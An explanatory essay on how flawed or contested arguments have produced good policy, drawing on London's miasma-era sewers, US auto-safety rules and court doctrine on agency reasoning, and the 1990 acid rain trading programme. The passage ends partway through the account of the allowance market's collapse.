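# When flawed or contested arguments produce good policy, and what happens to the policy later

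## What it means for a policy to rest on an argument

Victorian London built its main sewers largely because officials thought bad smells caused disease, and the sewers saved lives even though the theory was false. In 1977 American regulators moved to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused tumours in rats, but Congress ordered warning labels instead. Later research did not confirm the danger to people.

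A policy rests on an argument to the extent that, without the argument, nobody would have adopted the policy, or a court or legislature would now undo it. The stated rationale is the reason officials give in public or in the legal record. It may differ from the supporters' actual motives and from the benefits the policy delivers.

An argument behind a policy may be discredited, contested or exaggerated. It is discredited when later evidence convinces most experts in the field that it is false, as happened with the theory that bad smells cause disease. It is contested when informed people still dispute its premises. New evidence may yet support it, so a policy built on it is a bet that nobody can yet call a mistake. An argument is exaggerated when it gets the direction of an effect right but overstates its size. If a pollutant kills a tenth as many people as campaigners claimed, a cheap filter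 may still be worth its cost when an outright ban is not.

People can also make a sound argument for reasons that have little to do with it. In 1981 the US government dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Car insurers sued to save the rule, and their suit became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). Insurers pay out less when fewer people get hurt. Exposing that interest doesn't show whether airbags save lives, but the interest affects how long the support will last, because people who back a policy for a private reason may drop it when that reason goes away.

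### Argument and outcome

The soundness of an argument does not determine whether it leads to a good result. American regulators had required seat belts in all cars since 1967 but found that too few people wore them. Because belts protect only people who wear them, the regulators let manufacturers fit cars built from August 1973 with an "ignition interlock", which kept the car from starting until the belts were connected. The reasoning was sound, but drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress prohibited the government from requiring it or accepting it as compliance.

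| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound argument** | Airbags, which protect people who leave their belts undone | The ignition interlock |
| **Flawed argument** | London's sewers | Saccharin warning labels |

"Good" here means that a policy's measured benefits exceed its measured costs, compared with what would have happened without it. Where competent people disagree about the figures, the verdict includes that disagreement. Forecasts are a poor substitute for measurement, as the airbag rule shows. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that airbags and automatic belts could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 it thought the benefits might be minimal, against a cost of about $1 billion. Manufacturers' plans had changed, while NHTSA's opinion of the technology had stayed the same. The agency had assumed that manufacturers would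 put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them detached.

### From a flawed argument to a good policy

The simplest way for a flawed argument to produce good policy is by luck. Governments adopt thousands of rules, some of them on bad grounds, and some of those will do good by coincidence. The argument did not make a good result more likely, so a lucky success is no reason to trust the next argument of the same kind. People remember the rules that turned out well and forget the ones that did nothing, so a collection of famous cases will make flawed arguments seem more likely to produce good policy than they are.

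A wrong theory of a mechanism can produce good policy more often than chance would, because it may be right about where a causal chain starts even if it is wrong about the middle. Malaria takes its name from the Italian for "bad air", because people believed that marshes gave off a vapour that caused fever. In fact, marshes breed the mosquitoes that carry the parasite. Draining a marsh removes the source of both the supposed vapour and the mosquitoes, so fever declines whichever theory is true. A perfumed handkerchief does nothing, because it acts only on the vapour. Whether a policy based on the wrong theory works therefore depends on where in the chain it intervenes. Both theories start with marshes because people had correctly noticed that fever clustered around them before guessing at the reason.

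Several independent reasons may also favour the same act. Suppose there are three, each with an even chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one is sound is 87.5%. With *n* reasons, each sound with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that the reasons are independent and that each is sufficient, and either assumption can easily be wrong. Reasons that look separate often share a premise, such as a single forecast, and if it is false they fail together. Or the remaining sound reason may be too weak to justify the policy by itself.

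The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related situation, in which the different reasons belong to different people, and called it incompletely theorised agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) is about participants in legal controversies, who have to settle a case while disagreeing about fundamental principle. Sunstein argues that they agree on the result and on fairly narrow explanations for it, and offer no more theory than the case needs. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. This reverses the familiar picture of people who share broad principles and disagree over the details. In his view, the practice promotes social stability and lets people who differ show each other respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea to democratic discussion, and open with a passage in which John Stuart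 Mill observes that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends".

A town council might be voting on a lower speed limit outside a school. One member wants fewer injuries, another wants a quieter street, and a third thinks drivers have no right to impose risks on children. If a study then shows that slower traffic is no quieter, the limit loses one supporter and keeps two. Sunstein's account explains why refuting an argument may leave a policy unchanged. The council's agreement doesn't make the limit a good idea, since people can support a useless policy for different reasons. People who never agreed on what a policy was for will also find it hard to agree that it has failed.

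### What courts require of the stated rationale

Unlike town councillors, an American federal agency cannot keep its reasons vague. This rule comes from a dispute over shares. Between 1937 and 1940, while the Federal Water Service Corporation was submitting reorganisation plans to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Under the plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on condition that the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It reasoned that courts had long restricted trustees who trade in property they hold for others.

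In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court answered that courts had never applied such a rule to company officers merely because they were officers. The SEC's lawyers offered a better reason, drawn from the agency's long experience of how managers can steer a reorganisation. The Court would not uphold the order for that reason, because the SEC had not relied on it when it issued the order.

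Judges are more lenient with lower courts and legislatures than with agencies. An appeal court will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal legislation on grounds that Congress never stated. The *Chenery* opinion justifies the stricter treatment of agencies on the ground that Congress gave certain policy judgements to the agency alone, and a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the judgement itself. An agency can still reach the same result with a better reason, however. The SEC did so, and the Court upheld its decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). The bad reason had delayed the outcome by about six years and left the managers no better off.

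*State Farm* sets out how good an agency's reasons must be. The agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooks an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to pass as expertise. NHTSA had a respectable reason for dropping the airbag rule, since detachable belts might achieve little, but it still lost. One gap the appeals court had identified was that NHTSA never considered simply requiring airbags.

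The Court applied the same test to the repeal as it would have applied to a new rule. It presumed against any change in current policy that the agency's record does not justify, whether the change adds or removes regulation. A rule therefore stays in force even if the reason for adopting it turns out to be poor. To repeal it, the agency has to build a case, which opponents can challenge in court.

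An agency may base a policy on limited evidence if it deals with that evidence honestly. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to loosen its media ownership limits based on incomplete data. The commission had asked for better data and received none, and according to the law firm Severson, it made a reasonable prediction from what it had.

Congress carries almost no burden of this kind when it passes an ordinary economic or social law. A 1984 statute required cable television systems to obtain local franchises but exempted those that served only commonly owned buildings and didn't use public rights-of-way. Companies that ran wires from one rooftop satellite dish to several separately owned buildings challenged the distinction, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A challenger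 to such a law has to negate every conceivable basis for it. Congress's actual reasons are irrelevant, and the basis may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The justices identified two possible reasons for the exemption and held that either was enough. This kind of challenge is therefore unlikely to overturn an ordinary statute just because its rationale has been discredited.

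Courts require stronger evidence for laws that restrict speech because of its content. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but it asked the courts to accept the legislature's prediction of harm, which was based on competing psychological studies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Supreme Court refused. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that California bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

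California's main evidence was research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues, which the majority criticized harshly. In one study, children who had just played a violent game completed "explo_e" as "explode" more often than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects. California had not restricted cartoons, which made the majority doubt that protecting children was the state's real aim.

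Scalia allowed in his opinion that the games might present a problem. Justice Alito, who thought the law too vague to stand, accused the majority of dismissing a new technology too quickly, and Justice Breyer would have upheld the law on his own reading of the research. The argument for the law was contested, so it was not enough to save the law here, though it would have been more than enough under the *Beach* test.

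European Union law sets a standard for precaution somewhere between these two. The EU's Council had banned certain antibiotics as additives in animal feed because it feared that bacteria would become resistant to drugs people need. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, argued among other things that the Council had misapplied the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before the science is settled. The Court of First Instance (2002) upheld the ban, and rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

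They also set conditions, which the commentary *Precautionary Principle* quotes. Authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but they may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". They must first assess how likely and how serious the harm would be. A contested argument can meet these conditions.

A court can annul an EU measure because regulators misjudged a single study. The European Commission had classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled in certain powder forms. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification because the Commission had made a manifest error in judging the reliability of a study behind it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) let the annulment stand. The annulment does not settle whether the powder causes cancer. The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns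 titanium dioxide classification*, calls the 2025 judgment contradictory because the judges accepted that the General Court had exceeded its powers by questioning the scientific method but still upheld its result.

### Legal fragility, political fragility and lost trust

Legal fragility is the risk that a court will strike a policy down because its stated rationale fails the relevant test. This risk depends heavily on the policy's form. A court that would strike down an agency's rule because it rests on a weak argument may uphold an ordinary statute that rests on the same argument.

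Political fragility is the risk that elected officials will undo a policy, often after a backlash, meaning organised opposition that aims to repeal the policy, weaken it or restrict the people who advocated it. A policy can be politically fragile even when the argument for it has no flaws. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the requirement for airbags or automatic belts, finding substantial evidence for it. Congress turned against the seat-belt interlock two years later, although nobody had refuted the case for wearing a belt. It also outlawed continuous warning buzzers and gave itself a veto over future standards that manufacturers could meet with anything other than seat belts. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended the requirement for airbags or automatic belts because he expected public resistance, although he had found the technology feasible and affordable.

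When people lose trust in whoever made an argument, they may also doubt that source's sound claims. NHTSA raised this danger in 1981 when it explained why it was dropping the airbag rule. It warned that making drivers pay for belts they would only detach might result in the "poisoning" of popular sentiment toward later efforts to improve restraints. The agency was speculating in defense of a repeal, but the mechanism is plausible. Most people cannot check a technical argument and judge it partly by who is making it, so an exposed exaggeration makes the next warning from the same source less credible. This can happen even when the policy itself is secure. A statute's sponsors may have won the vote with a claim they later have to withdraw, even though no court would overturn the statute.

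## London's sewers and the theory that bad smells cause disease

### Miasma and Chadwick's campaign

For much of the nineteenth century, most doctors thought that people fell ill from breathing miasma, air corrupted by rotting matter. Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, lists corpses, sewage, rotting vegetation and the breath of the sick among its supposed sources. One professor claimed in 1844 that a butcher's wife grew fat from inhaling the smell of beef. Doctors thought the same miasma could cause cholera, typhoid or ordinary diarrhoea.

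The theory fitted what people saw. Cholera reached England in 1831 and killed far more people in filthy working-class districts than in wealthy ones. William Farr, who compiled the country's death statistics, found that cholera was rarer on high ground, as one would expect if heavy vapours settled in low places. These observations were accurate, but people had collected them with miasma in mind. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, the official figures on cholera deaths included the elevation of the land, but Farr did not add the victims' water sources until 1853.

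Edwin Chadwick, secretary of the commission that oversaw poor relief, turned the theory into a programme. In 1838 doctors working for the commission proposed ridding London of miasma by building lined sewers to connect houses and streets, supplying plenty of water, widening roads, and moving slaughterhouses and cemeteries away from busy areas (Bastos 2024, *Eradicating the germs of pauperism*). Chadwick's own report of 1842 sold more than 100,000 copies. He wanted cities to build a single system of pipes and sewers that would bring in water and use it to carry waste away.

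Reformers had a financial argument too. Epidemics killed wage earners, whose widows and orphans then ended up in workhouses. This argument depended only on the premise that filth causes disease, by whatever route, and that premise was largely right.

The Public Health Act of 1848 created a General Board of Health, with Chadwick as a leading member. The Board could approve sanitary spending that local governments asked for and issue rules during an epidemic, but it could do little else. Chadwick had more direct influence in London, where he also led the commission in charge of the sewers.

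The mistaken theory that bad smells cause disease did harm in London. It made getting sewage out from under people's houses seem urgent, and where the sewage went next seem much less important. The authorities made householders drain into the sewers and removed more than 30,000 cesspits in about six years. The sewers emptied into the Thames, which supplied much of London's drinking water. Cholera returned in 1848 and killed more than 14,000 people. Bastos and a BBC history both conclude that the policy made the disease worse.

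Nobody can say exactly how many of those deaths the policy caused, since the river was already dirty. But evidence from other towns suggests how much harm sewage in the water could do. The physician John Snow compared towns that had changed their water supply between the cholera epidemics of 1832 and 1849. Towns that switched from dirty water to clean had almost no cholera in the second epidemic, while those that replaced a scanty clean supply with one containing their own sewage had severe outbreaks.

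### Snow's comparison of two water companies

Snow was an expert on anaesthetic gases, and he doubted that cholera spread like a gas. Because the illness began in the gut, he reasoned in 1849 that patients swallowed something that multiplied inside them and left the body in their diarrhoea. This explained why doctors, who washed their hands and ate nothing at the bedside, usually stayed well, while people who came to a victim's funeral often fell ill. If sewage reached a river, the same material could infect everyone who drank from it.

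Snow could test this in South London, where the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company had once competed and had pipes running down the same streets. Both drew water from the dirty part of the Thames until the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream, beyond the reach of London's sewage, before the epidemic of 1853–54. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, Snow describes 300,000 people of all classes whose neighbours often drank different water. He thought the two companies' customers differed only in their water supply.

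Snow visited the houses where people had died and found out which company supplied their water. He asked for receipts instead of relying on the residents' word, and he tested the water for salt because seawater was coming unusually far up the Thames that summer. Southwark and Vauxhall water contained nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon, and Lambeth water less than one. From late August, Farr's district registrars took over the survey but did not use the salt test.

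| Deaths per 100,000 customers, 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 107 | 8 | about 13 |
| Last ten weeks | 916 | 180 | about 5 |
| Whole epidemic, Snow's count | 1,600 | 270 | about 6 |
| Board of Health's recount, 1853–54 | 1,250 | 370 | about 3.4 |

The gap narrowed as the epidemic went on. This was consistent with Snow's theory, since people who caught cholera from the water could pass it on at home.

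The Board of Health got a smaller ratio because its staff matched the addresses of the dead against lists of the companies' customers. Snow pointed out that many houses had no number and that poor families often gave the registrar a wrong one. He argued, correctly, that these errors would shrink the difference between the companies, because most of the deaths were among Southwark and Vauxhall customers and so most mistakes would move a death from that company to the other. Even in the Board's figures, the customers with dirty water died at more than three times the rate of their neighbours.

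The Board's scientific committee was not persuaded. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) describes the committee's investigation, which had a 352-page appendix covering wind, ozone, cloud and air pressure. The committee's own chemist and microscopist both rated Lambeth water the cleanest and Southwark and Vauxhall water among the worst. The microscopist, Arthur Hassall, saw swarms of comma-shaped organisms in every stool sample from cholera patients, but thought they were a result of the disease. But the committee decided that the pattern of cholera in London had more to do with air than with water. It rejected Snow's claim that a single pump had caused an outbreak in Soho, writing "we see no reason to adopt this belief".

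Some of the resistance to Snow's theory may have been self-protective. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* suggests that the reformers had a strong incentive to reject it, because they had promoted the sewers that emptied into the river. The committee's theory was also hard to refute, because it allowed that foul water might help to cause cholera. Evidence that water was a source was therefore consistent with the committee's theory, while evidence that it was not would have counted against Snow's.

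The Board's chief inspector, John Sutherland, thought that since everyone agreed that dirty water was dangerous, the dispute over how it did harm was "really of no great practical value". This is a reasonable defence of acting on a doubtful theory when both theories recommend the same thing, but in 1854 they often did not. Paneth and colleagues note that officials spent heavily on spreading lime in the streets of Soho to counter the vapours. Officials made no arrangements to isolate patients because they did not believe that patients were infectious.

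### Chadwick's fall

Chadwick had lost his post before any of these reports appeared. On 31 July 1854 Parliament refused to renew the Board of Health and dismissed its members, just as weekly cholera deaths in London were rising from 1 to 133. The next day it created a weaker Board that needed approval every year.

Paneth and colleagues attribute the decision to the irritation that the Board's reports had caused among business and medical interests, and to Chadwick's reputation as arrogant and uncompromising. The flaw in his argument had little to do with it. The committee that rejected Snow worked for the new Board, so the miasma theory outlasted its best-known advocate in government. A second epidemic during his tenure can't have helped him, and Bastos connects the brevity of his power with the decision to discharge sewage into the Thames. But most experts still thought bad air caused the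 disease, so few of his critics could have blamed him for contaminating the water.

### The Great Stink and Bazalgette's sewers

In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames smelled so bad that Parliament needed deodorisers to use its committee rooms. Passengers stopped using the boats, and *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*, an account from the period, describes people of all classes predicting an epidemic. According to History Is Now Magazine, the Metropolitan Board of Works, London's new public works authority, was planning at the start of June to put off the sewer question until October. Parliament instead granted the money for the sewers that year.

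The expected epidemic never came. Anglo-Celtic Connections' *The Great Stink* (2017), a genealogist's count of registered deaths, found fewer in the City of London district in 1858 than in any year from 1850 to 1854. One district is weak evidence, but if smells caused disease, the worst stench in the city's history should have produced a noticeable rise in deaths. An 1860 medical editorial, *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?*, expressed doubt that they did.

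The miasma theory's role in getting the sewers built is therefore less clear than the usual story suggests. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *London sewer system* says only that MPs' fears for their own health "may have" moved them. A river that drove away passengers and made Parliament nearly unusable was a good reason to build sewers even if the smell was harmless. But London had put up with a foul river for years, and fear of disease probably led people to treat it as an emergency rather than a nuisance.

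The Board's engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, understood that the old drains emptied at low tide and that the rising tide carried the sewage back up through the city. He built large sewers across the path of the old drains to catch their contents and carry them downstream towards the estuary. *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London* (Halliday, 1997) dates the work to 1859–74. Chadwick had moved sewage away from where people could smell it, but into their drinking water. Bazalgette's sewers kept it away from both, so they would have reduced disease whether the cause was bad smells or contaminated water.

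Cholera returned once more in 1866, in a part of east London that the new sewer system did not yet protect. The East London Water Company had let sewage-contaminated water into its supply, and 908 people died in one week, according to *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021). The outbreak helped win official acceptance for Snow's theory, eight years after his death.

The Museum of London's *Disease X* gives the sewers most of the credit for the absence of any major cholera outbreak in the city since then. That is probably too much credit, because cholera virtually disappeared from all of England after 1866, including towns where Bazalgette built no sewers, and an 1852 law had already begun to regulate London's water companies.

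### How much the sewers reduced mortality

Cholera killed more than 36,000 Londoners in four epidemics, but ordinary infections spread by faeces killed people every year. Economic historians disagree widely about how much sewers and clean water reduced deaths overall.

Chapman compared English towns' outstanding debts with their death rates and credited public investment with up to 60% of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900. Harris and Hinde found no obvious connection between investment and mortality, because death rates fell similarly in the countryside, where authorities had invested far less. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, object that Chapman's debt figures included borrowing for roads, gasworks and trams. They instead estimated the value of each town's sewers and waterworks by adding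 each year's spending and subtracting depreciation. In the 16 largest English towns outside London, sewers alone accounted for about 13% of the fall in mortality between 1880 and 1909. The effect was larger where towns had also invested in water.

Their explanation partly supports Chadwick. Cholera and typhoid spread mainly through water, but the diarrhoea that killed infants often spread by hands and flies. Removing filth from around houses therefore did good in itself, as Chadwick had said it would, although the smell did not cause the disease.

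Research on other countries suggests that water and sewer systems reduced deaths moderately. Most studies compare death rates within a city before and after it built these systems, while allowing for trends common to all cities. Gallardo-Albarrán (2024) surveys this research in *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* and concludes that infant mortality fell by roughly 10 to 30% once a city had clean water and sanitation. He warns that the method can give misleading estimates when cities build at different times and the effects change over the years.

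The best-known American estimate, by Cutler and Miller, credited water filtration and chlorination with about half of the fall in infant deaths in big cities between 1900 and 1936. When Anderson and colleagues corrected errors in the data, the estimated effect of filtration fell by more than 90%, although in a larger sample they still found that filtration cut infant mortality by 11 to 12%.

Gallardo-Albarrán cites an estimate that London's switch from intermittent to constant water supply explains 20 to 30% of the city's fall in waterborne disease between 1860 and 1910. That leaves the separate contribution of Bazalgette's sewers uncertain. The sewers almost certainly saved lives, but they were one of several causes of the decline, and they worked best alongside clean water, which officials who believed the miasma theory had less reason to insist on.

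### After germ theory

Bacteriologists overturned the miasma theory in the 1880s, but nobody proposed abandoning the sewers, which are still in use. London had already built and paid for them, so no official had to justify the decision again. Germ theory also provided a better reason for keeping sewage away from people. By then Parliament had passed laws in 1866, 1872 and 1875 requiring towns to provide clean water and sewage disposal, and local spending rose sharply.

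The fear of sewer air survived the arrival of germ theory because people used germs to explain why the air was dangerous without asking whether it was. A writer in *Extracts*, a collection of medical notes, accepted that germs caused diphtheria and typhoid but thought that they bred in sewers and floated into homes through the water closet. He recommended dripping arsenic or carbolic acid through the waste pipes. Braden, a Texan, still wrote in *The Prevention of Disease* (1902) that the purpose of good plumbing was to "quarantine your home against sewer air".

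Mistakes like these wasted money, but Hamburg's led to thousands of deaths. Max von Pettenkofer, an influential German hygienist, held that cholera could not become epidemic without a local "disposition", which depended especially on the level of water in the soil. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) recounts that he opposed Snow and did not believe the bacteriologists. Hamburg's medical officials largely shared his outlook, and the city was slow to filter its water, though arguments over who should pay also delayed it. Hamburg already had most of what Chadwick had asked for, having opened modern sewers in 1842 and waterworks in 1849.

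Altona, next door, also took its water from the Elbe, below the outlets of Hamburg's sewers, but filtered it. Cosgrove's *History of Sanitation* (1910) quotes a British medical officer who called the two places practically one city. They had much the same air and weather, so neither miasma nor the local climate could easily explain a large difference between them.

Cholera struck in August 1892 and, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Cholera Epidemic in Hamburg (1892)*, brought Hamburg's trade to a standstill for ten weeks. *History of Sanitation* gives death rates of 134.4 per 10,000 people in Hamburg and 23.0 in Altona. Hamburg lost 8,605 of its 640,000 inhabitants. At Altona's rate, it would have lost about 1,500.

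## The American acid rain law and its unexpected health benefits

The US Congress passed its acid rain law of 1990 to protect lakes and forests from the sulphur that power plants emitted. This reason was largely true, unlike the false one that led London to build its sewers, but it accounts for only a small part of the good the law has done. Most of the measured benefit has come from people living longer because they breathe in fewer sulphate particles.

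### What people feared from acid rain

Coal contains sulphur, and burning it releases sulphur dioxide. In the atmosphere this gas forms sulphuric acid and fine sulphate particles, which come down in rain and snow or settle out of dry air. Nitrogen oxides from power plants and vehicles form nitric acid in a similar way. The economists Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) recount in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that utilities met the local air quality standards of the 1970s by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which kept the air near the plants cleaner but sent the acid tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

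Some soils neutralise acid before it reaches the water. Where the soil is thin or the ground is steep and rocky, lakes and streams can turn acidic. Below about pH 5, many species of fish die from the acid or the aluminium it releases.

Some campaigners claimed far more. *The Debate Over Acid Precipitation* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, quotes the International Atlantic Salmon Foundation's claim that 48,000 North American lakes were "doomed to destruction". The foundation also called acid rain the "most serious and deadly environmental problem that man has ever faced". At the other extreme, some opponents of regulation held that nobody had demonstrated any damage. The auditors found broad agreement that certain lakes were vulnerable, but much weaker evidence of harm to forests and crops.

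In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a more careful estimate in *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants*. About 3,000 lakes and 23,000 miles of streams in the eastern states were already acidic or extremely vulnerable. Tree rings from Vermont to Tennessee showed that several species had grown more slowly since about 1960, but the office could not tell whether the cause was acid, ozone, drought or cold winters.

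In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which spent ten years and $537 million studying acid rain. It found that acid rain caused most of the acidification of eastern lakes and streams, but that only 4% of the lakes it sampled were acidic, according to Reason's *No Pap* (1990). It found damage to red spruce at high elevations but no evidence of harm to crops, and concluded that hundreds of lakes and streams would not recover without pollution controls. Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reports that NAPAP's director rejected both the view that acid rain was "a flat-out crisis" and that it was no problem.

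Both sides welcomed these findings. The coal industry's trade association thought they gave Congress time to find cheaper remedies, while an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they established the link between sulphur emissions and environmental damage. Congress went ahead with the law, which passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

### The trading system

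The law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins note that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different targets. Policymakers chose a cut that was large enough to satisfy environmentalists and a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush, and that was near the point where further cuts would become much more expensive. Concern about lakes and forests therefore explains why Congress acted better than it explains the size of the cut.

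The first phase, from 1995, covered the 263 dirtiest coal-burning units. From 2000 the law capped emissions at 8.95 million tons a year across about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel plants in the continental United States. The government gave each plant free allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that cut its emissions below its allocation could sell the spare allowances or save them for later, and a plant that found cuts expensive could buy more allowances. Plants owed a fine of $2,000 for each ton they emitted beyond their allowances. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and almost every plant complied.

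Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons. Trading made the cuts at least 15%, and perhaps as much as 90%, cheaper than they would have been under conventional rules. The law's timing was also lucky, because Congress had freed railways to set their own rates a decade earlier, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana much cheaper to ship east. That change accounts for about a third of the early reduction in emissions.

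### What the cuts were worth

Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason". They put the programme's benefits at $59–116 billion a year, in 2000 dollars, and its costs at $0.5–2 billion. They attribute more than 95% of the benefits to better health from lower levels of PM2.5, airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres. The figures in their table, however, imply a share of 90–94%.

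Their table can also be used to calculate what the programme would have been worth without the health benefits. In each range below, the lower figure is the smallest benefit divided by the largest cost, and the upper figure is the largest benefit divided by the smallest cost.

| Benefits counted | Billions of dollars a year | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems only | 0.5 | $0.25–1 |
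| Ecosystems and visibility | 4.5–6.5 | $2.25–13 |
| All benefits, including health | 59–116 | $30–232 |

The programme would at best have broken even on its ecosystem benefits alone. Its benefits would have exceeded its costs if better visibility were also counted, since the Office of Technology Assessment had already blamed sulphate haze for about half of the loss of visibility in the East. The case for the law did not depend entirely on health, but the health benefits made it much stronger. Even if the estimates wrongly credited the law with emission cuts that cheap rail freight produced, removing a third of the benefits would still leave a return of about $20 for each dollar spent.

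Later official estimates are even higher. The *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress 2011* (2011) valued the health benefits in 2010 alone at $170–430 billion, against costs of about $3 billion a year, or roughly $57 to $143 in benefits per dollar of cost.

### Whether anyone foresaw the health benefits

Schmalensee and Stavins overstate when they call the other benefits "completely unanticipated". The 1980 act that created NAPAP (*42 USC 8901*) already listed harm to public health among the possible effects of acid precipitation. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that sulphates and other particles might cause about 50,000 premature deaths a year in the United States and Canada, or 2% of all deaths.

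But the office cautioned that this estimate could be neither confirmed nor disproved without more research. Some researchers had found higher death rates where there was more sulphate in the air, while others thought the effect was negligible. Even the studies that found a link could not separate the effect of sulphates from that of other fine particles that tend to accompany them. Campaigners who argued in 1981 that acid rain harmed people mostly meant that acid water could carry toxic metals into drinking supplies and fish, and GAO found no firm evidence that anyone had become ill that way. So officials knew in the 1980s that sulphate might be killing people, but they could not have shown it, and Congress did not make preventing those deaths the main purpose of the law. The evidence accumulated quickly in the decade after the law passed.

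The health benefit was also less of a coincidence than "the wrong reason" suggests. People inhale the same sulphate that acidifies lakes, so cutting emissions at the chimney prevents both harms. Congress could instead have paid to add lime to the lakes to neutralise the acid, which GAO listed among the cheaper remedies. Liming would have addressed the stated rationale but done nothing for anyone's lungs. As with draining a marsh to prevent malaria, the policy did unplanned good because it tackled the problem at the source.

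### Whether the ecological argument was wrong

The core of the ecological argument has held up, although parts of it were exaggerated and the fear about crops did not hold up. Acid rain did acidify lakes, and a later review of alleged false alarms classes it as a real risk. The evidence of harm to forests grew stronger after 1990. Environmental Defense Fund's *More Pollution Cuts Needed To Protect Northeast From Acid Rain* describes a study that found acid deposition had contributed to the decline of red spruce across the eastern United States, and also of sugar maple.

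Almost everyone overestimated the speed of recovery. Decades of acid had changed the soils around the lakes, and reversing this took much longer than scientists had expected. Environmental Protection's *Acid Rain Study Show Substantial Decreases* (2012) reports that in 2006–08, more than a decade after the cuts began, 30% of the lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains were still receiving more acid than they could safely absorb. NAPAP saw early recovery in some places but thought many sensitive lakes and forests would not recover unless emissions fell further.

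The figure of $0.5 billion for ecosystems may understate the benefit, because it measures a single year early in a slow recovery and because economists find it harder to price a living lake than a hospital visit. At least one study of the Adirondacks suggested that the ecological benefits alone exceeded the programme's costs. Protecting ecosystems, the law's stated rationale, may yet turn out to have been enough to justify it, though nobody could have proved that from the first decade's results.

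Newer research on deaths leaves less doubt about the health benefits. Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, estimated people's exposure to particles from the sulphur dioxide of 480 coal power plants and combined this with individual death records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. *Health impact assessment of PM2.5 from uncovered coal trains* gives the resulting total as 460,000 deaths. The study covered 1999 to 2020, so the average was about 21,000 a year. This total counts deaths that occurred, so it does not directly measure how many the law prevented. But with a toll this high, it is hard to believe that cutting the same emissions by two-thirds saved only a few people. *Exploring Regional Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Exposure Reduction Pathways* puts the toll from American power generation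 at about 10,000 deaths a year even after large reductions.

### How the allowance market collapsed

The new evidence on health indirectly led to the collapse of the allowance market that had produced the benefits. By the late 1990s it was clear that sulphur dioxide was worth cutting well below the 1990 cap, but Congress had written the cap into the statute and given EPA no power to tighten it. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a lower cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee in 2005. EPA then tried to get the same result through its 2005 Clean Air Interstate Rule, which required plants in the affected states to surrender two extra allowances for each ton they emitted. The price of allowances rose above $1,200 a ton.

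North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that stop another state from meeting air quality standards. Under unlimited trading, a plant could buy allowances from across the country and keep polluting the state next door. On 11 July 2008 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that EPA had no authority to ignore this requirement and struck the rule down. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

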